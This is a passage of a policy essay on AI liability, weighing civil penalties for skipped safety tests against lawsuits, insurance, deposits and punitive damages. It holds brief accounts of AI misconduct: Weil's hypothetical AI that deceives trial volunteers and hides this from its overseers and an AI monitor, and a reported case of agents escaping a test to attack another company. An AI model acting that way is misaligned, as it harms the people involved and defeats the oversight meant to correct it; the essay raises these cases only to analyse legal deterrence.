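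An evaluator with that access could discover that a developer had skipped its biological weapons test, which a study of published frameworks could not reveal. The evaluator still couldn't show that running the test would have prevented an attack. To show that, the developer would have to rely on experiments with the test itself, such as planting a known dangerous ability in a model and checking whether the testers find it.

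## Is it fair to punish conduct that hurt no one?

A penalty might make developers more careful and still be unfair. Suppose California finds out about the skipped biological weapons test after people have used the model for a year without incident. The developer could object that it has wronged no one. Philosophers of law have argued about this objection for decades, mostly using drunk drivers and loaded guns as examples.

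### Is a risk already a harm?

In *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, Bowen (2022) describes a woman who plays Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. The gun doesn't fire, the housemate never finds out, and the woman never does it again. Bowen assumes that what she did matters morally, and asks why.

One answer is that she harmed her housemate just by putting her at risk. *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein, 2003) defends this view. As Bowen presents the argument, people want not to be at risk, and frustrating that desire makes their lives go worse. John Oberdiek appeals to autonomy instead, arguing that a risk narrows the future open to a person. Jotwell's *Are Risks Wrong?* (2013) notes that Oberdiek means the risk itself, not any distress it causes. On either view, a developer might harm the public just by releasing a dangerous model.

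Rowe (2021) disagrees in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* In one of his examples, which Stefánsson reproduces, a machine spins 20 lottery balls and will fire a gun at an unsuspecting man on a park bench if it draws number 13. A perfect predictor can see that number 13 will not come up. Someone who looked after the man's interests and knew of the prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk, so Rowe concludes that the risk itself does not harm him.

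In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that if anyone could predict the draw perfectly, there was no risk. He defines a risk by the best judgement anyone could make from all the relevant facts. This answers Rowe, but it gives the developer a defence if the facts at release already showed that the untested model could not help anyone build a weapon. In that case there was no risk, and the developer harmed nobody even on Stefánsson's account.

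Bowen has a different objection to counting risk as a harm. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of an electric shock and another has a 25% chance of the same shock, which would do 100 units of harm. If risk is a harm in proportion to its probability, the first person has already suffered 50 units and the second 25 before any shock occurs. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although their injuries are the same. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so both end at 100. But then the shock adds 50 units of harm for the first person and 75 for the second, and it is hard to see why the same shock should be worse for the person who was less likely to get it.

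Bowen's objection seems strong, and Zhou, who defends a version of Finkelstein's view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, accepts that most writers reject that view. But rejecting Finkelstein's view doesn't excuse the woman with the gun. Rowe allows that imposing a risk can be wrong without being a harm, though he thinks it is then less objectionable. Bowen suggests that people may have a right to be safe both from actual harms and from harms that could easily have happened.

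The dispute matters most for compensation. Scheuerman (2024), in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, argues that risk alone is not harm and that private plaintiffs should not be compensated for it. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, propose letting people sue over unreasonable risks before anyone gets hurt. A civil penalty avoids much of this dispute because it doesn't compensate anyone. The state can justify the penalty by showing that the developer did something wrong, even if no one was left worse off.

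### Two careless drivers

Two drivers look at their phones for the same five seconds on similar streets. A child runs in front of one car and is killed, while the other driver gets home safely. The drivers were equally careless, and the outcomes differed only because of luck.

Philosophers call this problem moral luck. Simons (1999), in *Negligence*, lists Thomas Nagel, Bernard Williams and Tony Honoré among those who accept that luck can affect how we should judge people, and Joel Feinberg and Steven Sverdlik among the critics. Legal systems usually give luck a great deal of weight. In England the maximum sentence for dangerous driving is two years in prison, but it rises to life if the driving causes a death.

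Simons separates two theories of what offenders deserve. If it depends on the harm they caused, the lucky driver deserves much less punishment than the unlucky one, but if it depends on their culpability, meaning how blameworthy they were, both deserve the same. Under the second theory, the developer's complaint of unfairness applies instead to systems that punish only after harm. Suppose two developers skip the same test for the same reason and an attacker happens to choose one of their models. Such a system would let the other developer go unpunished because of the attacker's choice, even though both are equally culpable.

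Knowing the outcome can also distort how people judge carelessness. In a 1995 experiment, Kamin and Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against flooding. Of those judging beforehand, 24% thought the precaution worth taking, but 57% of those told that a flood had followed thought the city negligent for not taking it. An inspector who finds a missing test before any disaster is less likely to make this mistake.

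There is still a case for giving outcomes some weight. The dead child's family has a claim that nobody has against the lucky driver, and many people would find identical treatment cold. German law compromises by punishing drunk driving with up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the driver endangers someone. AI law could similarly impose the same penalty on any developer that skips the test, and also make the developer pay damages to victims if the omission contributes to an injury.

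### When breaking the rule was safe

The argument from luck assumes that both drivers took a risk, but some people break safety rules without taking one. Lee and Sarch, in *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*, imagine a chemist called Rhea who has spent decades disposing of hazardous waste. She handles a dangerous new kind of waste more safely than the industry requires, but she hates paperwork and doesn't apply for the permit. Under American law she could face up to five years in prison.

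Lawyers call such an offence *malum prohibitum*, wrong because the law forbids it, as opposed to *malum in se*, wrong in itself. Many philosophers think the state may punish people as criminals only for moral wrongs, because a conviction condemns them. If Rhea did nothing immoral, convicting her seems unjust.

In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, Douglas Husak, a leading critic of the growth of criminal law, discusses crimes that do not always cause harm. His later book *Overcriminalization* sets out seven limits on what the state may make a crime. According to Green, in *Is There Too Much Criminal Law?*, these include that the law must target a serious harm or evil, that the conduct must be wrongful, that there must be evidence the law works, and that it must reach no further than necessary. Husak accepts that a practical rule will sometimes catch a person who knows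 they are acting safely, but thinks society should tolerate this only reluctantly.

Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, are less troubled by punishing conduct that hurt no one. They separate two principles that writers often confuse. One gives the state a reason to criminalise conduct that is itself harmful or dangerous. The other gives it a reason to regulate conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm, even though the rule will also cover some safe conduct.

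Duff and Marshall's example is a driver who is over the alcohol limit but knows from tests that she can still drive safely. The first principle gives no reason to punish her. Under the second, the state could start by urging people to drive only when fit, but some would ignore the advice and others would not know how much alcohol was too much. A fixed limit solves both problems. An exception for anyone who can drive safely after drinking would defeat the limit, because overconfident drivers would apply it to themselves. So the safe driver must obey to keep the rule workable for everyone else. If the limit is sensible and the burden on her is reasonable, they think she owes her fellow citizens this obedience and wrongs them by breaking the limit.

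Their argument does not cover badly designed rules or rules that impose an unreasonable burden. They also insist that a court should not sentence the driver as though she had been unfit to drive unless the prosecution proves it. Likewise, a judge setting a penalty for a skipped biological test should not assume that the model was dangerous.

Even so, the developer has a weaker excuse than Rhea, who already knew that her method was safe. The developer skipped the test meant to show whether the model was dangerous. In that respect, the developer is more like another of Duff and Marshall's drivers, who goes round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If no car is coming, the driver endangers nobody but still risked doing so. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, Duff describes the fault in culpable risk-taking as indifference to other people's interests. That description fits managers who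 skip a test to meet a launch date much better than an engineer who forgets to run it.

Rhea's defence suits other breaches of AI law. A developer that runs every test and publishes its report a week late has probably endangered nobody. The state can reasonably fine it to keep reports arriving on time, but the fine should be small.

A developer might also say that it knew its new model was too weak to help with a weapon. This excuse is less persuasive under SB 53 than it would be from Rhea, because the developer wrote the promise itself. It could have exempted weaker models in advance, much like the special licence Duff and Marshall imagine for drivers who pass an advanced test.

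### What happened when anyone in Illinois could sue

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets private people, rather than the state, collect money for violations. It requires companies to give written notice and get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans. If a company violates a person's rights under the act, that person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation, $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one, or their actual losses if those are higher.

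In 2014, the Six Flags amusement park near Chicago took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for his season pass. His mother, Stacy Rosenbach, sued because the company had not obtained the written consent that Illinois law required. She did not claim anyone had stolen or misused the print. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court let her sue. It reasoned that a person can't replace a stolen thumbprint as they would a password, so making people wait for misuse before suing would defeat the purpose of the law. It also thought complying would cost companies little.

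The law is easy to defend up to this point, because it protects people's control over something they can't change, and a company can avoid liability with a short form. The trouble came from how the court counted violations. White Castle, a hamburger chain, had its workers scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use company computers. A manager, Latrina Cothron, alleged that for about ten years after the Act passed, the company did this without proper consent. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the court ruled 4–3 that every scan was a separate violation.

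White Castle estimated that damages for up to 9,500 current and former workers could exceed $17 billion, or almost $1.8 million each, without any worker having to prove that a fingerprint had been misused. The dissenting judges argued that a worker loses control of a fingerprint only once, when the company first takes it. The majority answered that the statute's wording left it no choice, but added that trial judges could award less and asked the legislature to look at the problem.

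In August 2024, the legislature amended the Act so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric information by the same method. On White Castle's figures, the maximum damages for collecting the prints would fall to $9.5 million for negligence, or $47.5 million for recklessness. The Act still allows claims without injury. Federal trial judges soon disagreed about whether the amendment applied to cases already filed.

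The $17 billion figure was unfair mainly because it depended on how often employees checked their pay, which has little to do with how badly White Castle behaved. A similar AI law could let each of a developer's 100 million users claim $1,000 for one skipped test, for a total of $100 billion. SB 53 prevents this by allowing only the attorney general to seek its penalties.

But leaving enforcement to the state can delay it. Texas passed its own biometric law in 2009 and let only its attorney general enforce it. The first lawsuit came in 2022, against Meta, which agreed to pay $1.4 billion two years later. By then, private plaintiffs in Illinois had won a $650 million settlement from the same company. A legislature could allow private lawsuits but cap the total a company owes for one decision.

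### When is a duty too vague?

A person should be able to find out what the law requires before being punished for breaking it. American courts call this fair notice. The Supreme Court applied it in *Connally v. General Construction* (1926) to an Oklahoma law that made contractors pay state workers the "current rate" of wages in the locality. Nobody could tell how large a locality was or which of several wages was current, so the Court held that the law was too vague to support a criminal penalty.

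The word "reasonable" does not automatically make a law too vague, since negligence law depends on it. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that laws with civil penalties can be less precise than criminal laws, and that businesses can be expected to read the rules and ask officials about them. A law is also easier to defend against a claim of vagueness if it requires proof that the defendant knew what it was doing.

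Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and, according to the FTC, took payment details from more than 619,000 customers. The FTC charged Wyndham with unfairly careless security. Wyndham objected that nobody had told it what security the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the company had fair notice if it could foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair. The FTC had published a security guide, and after the second attack Wyndham could hardly claim that such a finding was unforeseeable.

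AI developers have little guidance, because there are few court decisions on AI testing and experts disagree about which tests work. A duty to take "reasonable" steps against catastrophe could fairly support a penalty if a developer did no testing at all, but it would be a poor basis for one if the developer chose between two respectable tests and a regulator later disliked the choice.

Several measures can make a vague duty fairer:

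- **Advance guidance** tells a company what to do before it acts. The regulator could publish examples of adequate testing, or answer a developer's questions before a launch. The guidance needs regular updates, or companies will follow old advice after the danger has changed.
- **Time to correct a breach**, like the 60 days that Texas allows under its AI law, suits a missing document. It suits a skipped safety test badly, because the public has already faced the risk by the time the developer runs it. A law could allow correction only for breaches that create no danger.
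- **A good-faith defence** protects a company that made an honest and reasonable mistake. SB 53 has one for false statements but not for breaking a framework. Extending it would help the developer with the forgetful engineer only if the developer had a sensible system for catching such errors.

Courts can also treat what a rule means and whether to punish a violation as separate questions. The Environmental Protection Agency fined General Electric $25,000 for distilling a contaminated solvent before burning it. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the agency's interpretation of its rule but cancelled the fine, because the company could not have known of that interpretation from the text. In a dispute like the one between OpenAI and the Midas Project, a court could similarly adopt the stricter reading of an ambiguous framework for the future without penalising the earlier release. But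 a developer has less right to this leniency than General Electric had, because it chose the ambiguous words itself and might benefit from them.

### How large can a fair penalty be?

Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the United States with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was legal, and he was taking it abroad to repay a lawful debt. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that confiscating all of it, as the government wanted, would violate the constitutional ban on excessive fines. His crime was only a failure to report, and it had deprived the government only of information.

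His case is close to a pure process violation, and the Court allowed punishment but limited its size. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2005 to a civil penalty against the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. It told judges to consider the defendant's culpability, the relationship between the harm and the penalty, the penalties under similar laws, and the defendant's ability to pay. A judge may therefore still consider harm when deciding whether a penalty is excessive.

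This can conflict with deterrence, which calls for larger fines when violators are harder to catch. In the earlier example, a $1 billion fine deterred developers from skipping a $300 million precaution when the detection rate was 30%. That fine also matched the expected harm from a year without the precaution. At a 5% detection rate, the fine needed is $6 billion, six times the expected harm, so the few developers that get caught pay for those that don't. Better inspection therefore makes penalties fairer as well as more effective.

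### Companies are not people in the dock

Many of these objections come from writing about criminal law, and they are somewhat weaker when applied to a large company facing a civil penalty. Husak imagines a state that wants people to eat fewer doughnuts. He thinks it needs only a minor reason to tax doughnuts or ban ads for them, but a far better one to make eating them a crime, because people have a right not to be punished. A developer that pays a $1 million civil penalty does not go to prison or get a criminal record. It also has lawyers to read the rules, and it chose to enter a dangerous business for profit.

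A company therefore has a much weaker complaint than Rhea when it says it did nothing immoral. Its complaint about luck is weaker too, since the state can justify a fine as a way to change what companies do without claiming that each company fined deserves it. The evidence that a rule works can also be less certain than Husak would demand for a crime, because a mistaken fine costs money but doesn't take away anyone's liberty.

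Vagueness and excessive penalties remain serious objections even for the largest companies. Shareholders who knew nothing about a violation pay for it, although they would have gained from the money it saved. A fine that bankrupts the company also puts its employees out of work. A legislature can't remove the problem just by calling a punishment civil. Duff and Marshall point out that the European Court of Human Rights looks past a government's label when it decides whether a charge is criminal.

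The objections apply in full when prosecutors charge an individual. In the early 1970s, inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse owned by the supermarket chain Acme. Prosecutors charged Acme's president, John Park, who worked in Philadelphia and had told subordinates to deal with the problem. The government did not have to show that anyone had become ill or that Park had meant to break the law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so.

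SB 53 creates only civil penalties. If a legislature wanted to imprison executives over a skipped test, the fairness arguments would support requiring proof that they knew about the duty and knowingly or recklessly ignored it. The managers in the example would meet that standard if they knew the company had promised the test in its framework, but the engineer who forgot to run it would not.

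## Which approach fits harm that is diffuse, delayed, catastrophic or hard to trace?

Even if the state can fairly punish careless conduct that hurt no one, it still has to decide when to do so and when to rely on lawsuits. That choice depends largely on the kind of harm. Courts struggle most with AI harm that affects millions of people slightly, appears years later, exceeds what any company could pay, or involves several systems at once.

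### Small losses spread over millions

Suppose an airline's AI assistant wrongly tells ten million passengers that they don't qualify for a $4 baggage refund. Together they lose $40 million, but none will hire a lawyer over $4. A class action lets one person sue on behalf of everyone, but companies can often use their contracts to prevent class actions. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced a contract term that made customers bring such claims individually.

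A state attorney general can sue over the assistant's false statements without identifying any passengers, and the airline's contract with its customers doesn't bind the state. But the attorney general has to notice the problem first, and people who lose $4 seldom complain.

The state can win a case against a company that misleads its customers because a law already bans doing so. Other diffuse harms, such as chatbots slightly dulling the reasoning of millions of students, break no rule and give no single person much of a claim. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that lawsuits can't deal with political disinformation either. For climate change he prefers a tax, because governments can measure the carbon dioxide a company emits. A similar tax would be hard to apply to chatbots because nobody can measure how much a conversation damages public debate.

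### Damage that appears after years

Suppose hospitals use an AI system to set doses of a common drug. The doses are slightly too high, and 12 years later patients' kidneys begin to fail. By then the developer may have closed, and the hospitals may have deleted their records. The threat of a lawsuit that far off also gives the developer little incentive to be careful. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a $100 million bill due in 12 years as a cost of about $32 million today, and its managers may expect to have left by then.

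If the law required a clinical trial and the developer skipped it, a regulator could fine the developer before any patient fell ill. A duty to keep dosing records would preserve the evidence patients need later. But if nobody suspected a danger to the kidneys, the trial might not include tests for it.

An agency may also discover a violation too late to seek a penalty. US agencies generally have five years to do so, and in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013) the Supreme Court held that this period starts when a fraud occurs, not when the agency discovers it. In many states, the time limit for a personal injury suit starts only when the victim discovers the injury. Patients might therefore still be able to sue over the missing trial after a federal agency's deadline has passed. Conduct-based enforcement suits delayed harm only if inspectors look for violations early.

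### A disaster larger than any firm's assets

Liability does little to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the firm, as in the earlier example of a developer with $20 billion. According to an article in Noema, a company that owed compensation for a million deaths would have "no further reason to care" about causing more harm.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) doubts that limited assets are the main problem, contrary to Trout's earlier work. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a $20 billion judgment would not ruin them. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Overconfidence and the race for customers may matter more.

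But Trout chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, and a pandemic could cost far more. The point about motives is stronger, and it also applies to fines, because executives who believe they must win a race may treat a fine as a cost of competing.

A penalty for skipping a test for biological weapons risks can at least be small enough for the developer to pay and large enough to deter violations. The penalty fails if the legislature sets it too low, nobody inspects the developer, or the test can't detect the danger.

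### An attack aided by several models

An attacker might use one company's model to find a flaw in hospital software and another's to write code that exploits it, then run a downloaded model on a private computer to write emails that trick staff into giving the attacker access. Each developer can argue that its own model's help was harmless or easy to find elsewhere, and no company has records of how the downloaded model was used.

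Sometimes the link between conduct and harm is too indirect to satisfy any causation doctrine. In an example from Weil, no court would hold Meta liable if it released a model that helped Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI felt pressure to hurry as a result, and OpenAI's next system hurt someone.

An authority enforcing rules of conduct can ask each developer whether it ran its misuse tests, watched for suspicious accounts and kept its logs, without having to reconstruct the attack. But all three developers might have complied, because if they test their models separately, they may miss a danger that arises only when the models are used together. One of the developers may also be abroad, beyond the authority's reach.

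Nuclear law avoids the problem of tracing by "channelling" all liability to the reactor's operator, even if a supplier was at fault. Tran doubts that this would transfer easily to AI, which has no obvious equivalent of the operator. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model could not pay for a disaster. If lawmakers made the model developers liable instead, they would still have to divide the bill among them.

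### The case for waiting until harm occurs

Liability doesn't require anyone to list the right precautions in advance. A regulator writing rules for chatbots in 2023 would probably have required tests for harmful answers, but might not have thought of agents escaping from a test and attacking another company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Rules about harmful answers would have been irrelevant to that attack, but Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for the damage.

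Weil adds that rules are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but bad at making them look for new ones. Under strict liability, a developer pays even for accidents that no known precaution would have prevented, so it has a reason to invent one. A jury also knows more than the regulator did, because the system has already failed and the way it failed is evidence of how dangerous it was.

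*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) makes a related case for paying more attention to what happens after harm. AI systems change through retraining and contact with users, so no list of risks can be complete, and nobody knows how likely or severe the harms will be. Tran looks for precedents in other fields. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault, including in countries with weak courts. The nuclear treaties combine three layers of funding: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states.

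Tran is right that victims need more than fines paid to the state. But Tran's argument shows only that prevention will be incomplete. It doesn't show that compensation will make developers more careful. If nobody could have foreseen a danger, developers can't know which precaution to take, although the threat of liability might persuade them to slow down or do more research. The complexity that defeats regulators also makes it hard for victims to prove who hurt them, which is why Tran considers funds that don't require such proof. But a fund that charges every developer the same rate gives no developer a reason to take more care. The nuclear compensation layers also total only €1.5 billion.

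A rule doesn't have to name every danger. For example, a duty to investigate strange behaviour, report it and stop until someone has explained it would apply to failures no one predicted. Tran would keep prevention and add layers of compensation. That combination is sensible for harms someone can pay for, but it leaves open how to deter the largest ones.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk when they cause a smaller accident. He imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and it hides this from its human overseers and another AI monitoring it. The drug injures 100 participants, at a cost of $100,000 each.

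The participants sue and recover $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury then considers how much more damage a system that would deceive its overseers could have done in a bigger job. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion. The jury awards that amount as punitive damages, or $20 million to each participant.

American law does not currently allow this. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. He thinks courts or legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional limit would be harder to change.

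Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also argues that developers might find good lawyers a better investment than safety and that juries' estimates of the risk would vary widely. A jury that put the risk at 2% instead of 0.2% would award $20 billion. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, at least implicitly, and before they have seen the system fail.

The proposal also depends on near misses being common. Suppose only one in ten systems this dangerous leads to a successful lawsuit. A developer would then expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. A court could make up the difference by awarding $20 billion, but that could bankrupt the developer, which is the problem Weil set out to solve.

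Weil accepts that his plan would work badly if developers expected few warning shots. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he acknowledges that companies might eliminate small accidents without doing much about catastrophes. He would therefore base damages partly on whether preventing the small harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. This is sensible, but the jury would have to make another difficult estimate.

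### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided enough money to cover it instead. The developer would start paying for the risk immediately, and someone more cautious would have a say in the launch.

Insurers are mostly avoiding the risk for now. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. One criterion for an insurable risk in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) is that someone can assess its probability and severity. Nobody can yet do this well for an AI catastrophe.

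Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in the 2025 paper that insurers improve safety only if their inspections, prices and conditions outweigh this effect. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that insurers can improve safety for disasters such as oil spills, but that insuring frequent small releases sometimes makes firms less careful.

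Nuclear power provides mixed evidence. The operator of Three Mile Island already had liability insurance when one of its reactors partly melted down in 1979. Afterward, American operators created a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, and a body to inspect each other's plants. The inspections now affect premiums. Trout considers this arrangement a success, but it took an accident to bring it about.

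Insurers are less useful against slow harms, because the policyholder may be gone before anyone claims, and against crimes, because criminals change their methods. Insurers may also find it cheaper to help a client hide evidence of carelessness than to make the client safer. Strict liability would reduce that incentive, because the client would have to pay even if it had been careful. But Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if their insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth.

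How well an insurance requirement works therefore depends on its design. Trout expects little from a law that makes many companies buy $100 million of cover and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. A better law would make only the few most advanced developers buy at least $2 billion of cover against named catastrophes, and would bar them from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for smaller policies, or $18 million to $30 million for $300 million of cover. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover more than about $500 million. The government could then encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers offer joint cover if the developers didn't.

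Even a $2 billion policy limit would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the insurer would owe nothing for the rest. Trout thinks precautions against smaller disasters would mostly reduce the risk of larger ones too. This is plausible for agents escaping from a laboratory, which could cause minor or enormous damage. It is less convincing for a pandemic, where most of the expected harm may come from the worst cases.

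*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses making the rest of the industry pay whatever a bankrupt developer still owes. Rivals would then have a reason to watch each other. But in 1975 Congress made nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident, and they didn't start policing each other until after Three Mile Island.

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government act as the insurer. Developers would pay a fee before each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk. The survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted, which in theory encourages honesty. To stop developers from lowering their own fees, the government could exclude each developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. If a catastrophe destroyed the government too, no one would compensate the victims, but the developer would already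 have paid the fee.

### Payments triggered before a disaster

A law could also fine developers for deploying uncertified models. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) explains why a fine might deter them when the fear of catastrophe does not.

Two rivals are racing to deploy a very powerful system. The chance that it is safe is *π*, the prize is *V*, the investment is *I*, and a failure would cost each rival *D*. If the winner takes the whole prize, the average payoffs are:

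- *πV − (1 − π)D − I* for deploying first;
- *−(1 − π)D* for waiting while the other deploys.

The cost of a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Each rival will deploy once *V* is above *I/π*, however bad a failure would be. Suppose *π* is 80%, *I* is $10 billion and *D* is $100 billion. The rivals will race for any prize above $12.5 billion, even though deployment makes them better off as a pair only if the prize is above $62.5 billion.

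Under Tan's remedy, a developer must deposit money with an independent custodian before it deploys. If it deploys without an independent safety certificate, it loses the deposit, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the deployment is certified and safe, the developer gets the money back.

Tan calculates that the deposit would have to be twice the cost of a global disaster (2*D*, or $200 billion here) and admits that no one could deposit that much. But this calculation assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. Under the rule Tan describes, a developer that deploys without a certificate always loses it. By the same reasoning, the deposit would then need to be only 2*(1 − π)D*, or $40 billion. That is still a huge sum, but a few companies could raise it. Even a smaller deposit would discourage some reckless launches.

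The result depends on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. If waiting would persuade the other to slow down, catastrophe would no longer be equally likely either way, and fear for their own survival would restrain them both. A developer might also give up the deposit to win an enormous prize, so Tan suggests making the winner share the prize. And if the certification tests can't detect the danger, a developer can deploy a dangerous model and still get its deposit back.

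The government could also block a model's release. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes an October proposal to allow this if a model imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were considering a draft that combined a similar power with a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws. Blocking a release works even if the developer couldn't pay for a disaster, but officials may find it hard to show that a danger is imminent before anyone has used the model.

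### Should following the rules be a defence?

Developers may ask for protection from lawsuits if they comply, in return for accepting safety rules. A full defence ends the lawsuit. Michigan had one for medicines from 1996 to 2024, so patients generally couldn't sue over a drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, unless the company had deceived or bribed the agency. With a partial defence, compliance is evidence of care, but a jury can still decide the company should have done more.

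Under US medical device law, a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits depends on how closely the government reviewed the device. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared as similar to older ones, a type of review that took an average of 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred most state-law claims over a heart catheter that had gone through full approval, which took an average of 1,200 hours.

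By that logic, following a framework under SB 53 should count for very little, because no official approves it. If compliance were a full defence, a developer could write a weak framework, follow it and escape liability. If independent evaluators had thoroughly tested a model, a court could reasonably presume that the developer had been careful. Victims should still be able to rebut that presumption by showing that the developer knew of a danger the tests had missed.

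A full defence would weaken deterrence most for harms the developer could afford to pay for, because liability does little to prevent trillion-dollar catastrophes anyway. It would also leave victims to bear their own losses.

A safe harbour for reporting is easier to justify. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a White House task force urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. Similarly, American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involves an accident or a crime. An AI version could waive some fines for a developer that promptly reported an honest mistake, but it should not take away victims' right to sue or excuse managers who deliberately skipped a test.

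The hybrids differ most in what happens after a catastrophe that leaves no working court or solvent company.

| Hybrid | Who sets the standard | Evidence needed | Who pays | If no court or solvent company is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages after a near miss | A jury, after the accident | An injury and an estimate of the wider risk | Developer | Only awards from earlier accidents could have deterred it |
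| Compulsory private insurance | Insurers, within limits set by law | A risk estimate for the premium, proof of liability for a claim | Developer, then insurer | Victims get at most the policy limit, if the insurer survives |
| Government insurance fee | Surveyed experts | A forecast of the risk | Developer, then taxpayers | The developer has already paid the fee |
| Deposit lost for uncertified deployment | The certifier | A missing certificate | Developer | The developer has already lost the deposit |
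| Full compliance defence | Whoever wrote the rule | Proof of compliance | Victims | It makes no difference |
| Partial compliance defence | The rule-maker, then a jury | Proof of compliance and of any remaining carelessness | Developer, if the jury finds it careless | It makes no difference |

### Matching the tool to the harm

Lawmakers can use both approaches. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on one day in October 2026, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers and a senior Senate Democrat proposed a framework for catastrophic risks. The House proposal was Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A biological attack planned with several models would be catastrophic and hard to trace, and both are reasons to check developers' conduct beforehand. Strict liability is better suited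 to a slow injury that nobody foresaw, provided someone can still pay damages.

| Type of harm | Better primary tool | Useful supplement | The match assumes that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small losses spread over millions | State lawsuits over the conduct, with civil penalties | Refunds and class actions | A rule already bans the conduct, and the state notices it |
| Damage that appears after years | Testing and record-keeping duties, enforced early | Long deadlines for lawsuits, backed by insurance or a fund | Someone can say which danger to test for |
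| A disaster larger than any firm's assets | Checks before release, backed by large penalties or a power to block | Compulsory insurance and punitive damages after near misses | Tests can detect the danger well enough to justify their cost |
| An attack aided by several models | Duties on each developer to test, monitor and keep logs | A shared compensation fund | The authority can reach the main developers, and testing each model separately reveals enough of the danger |
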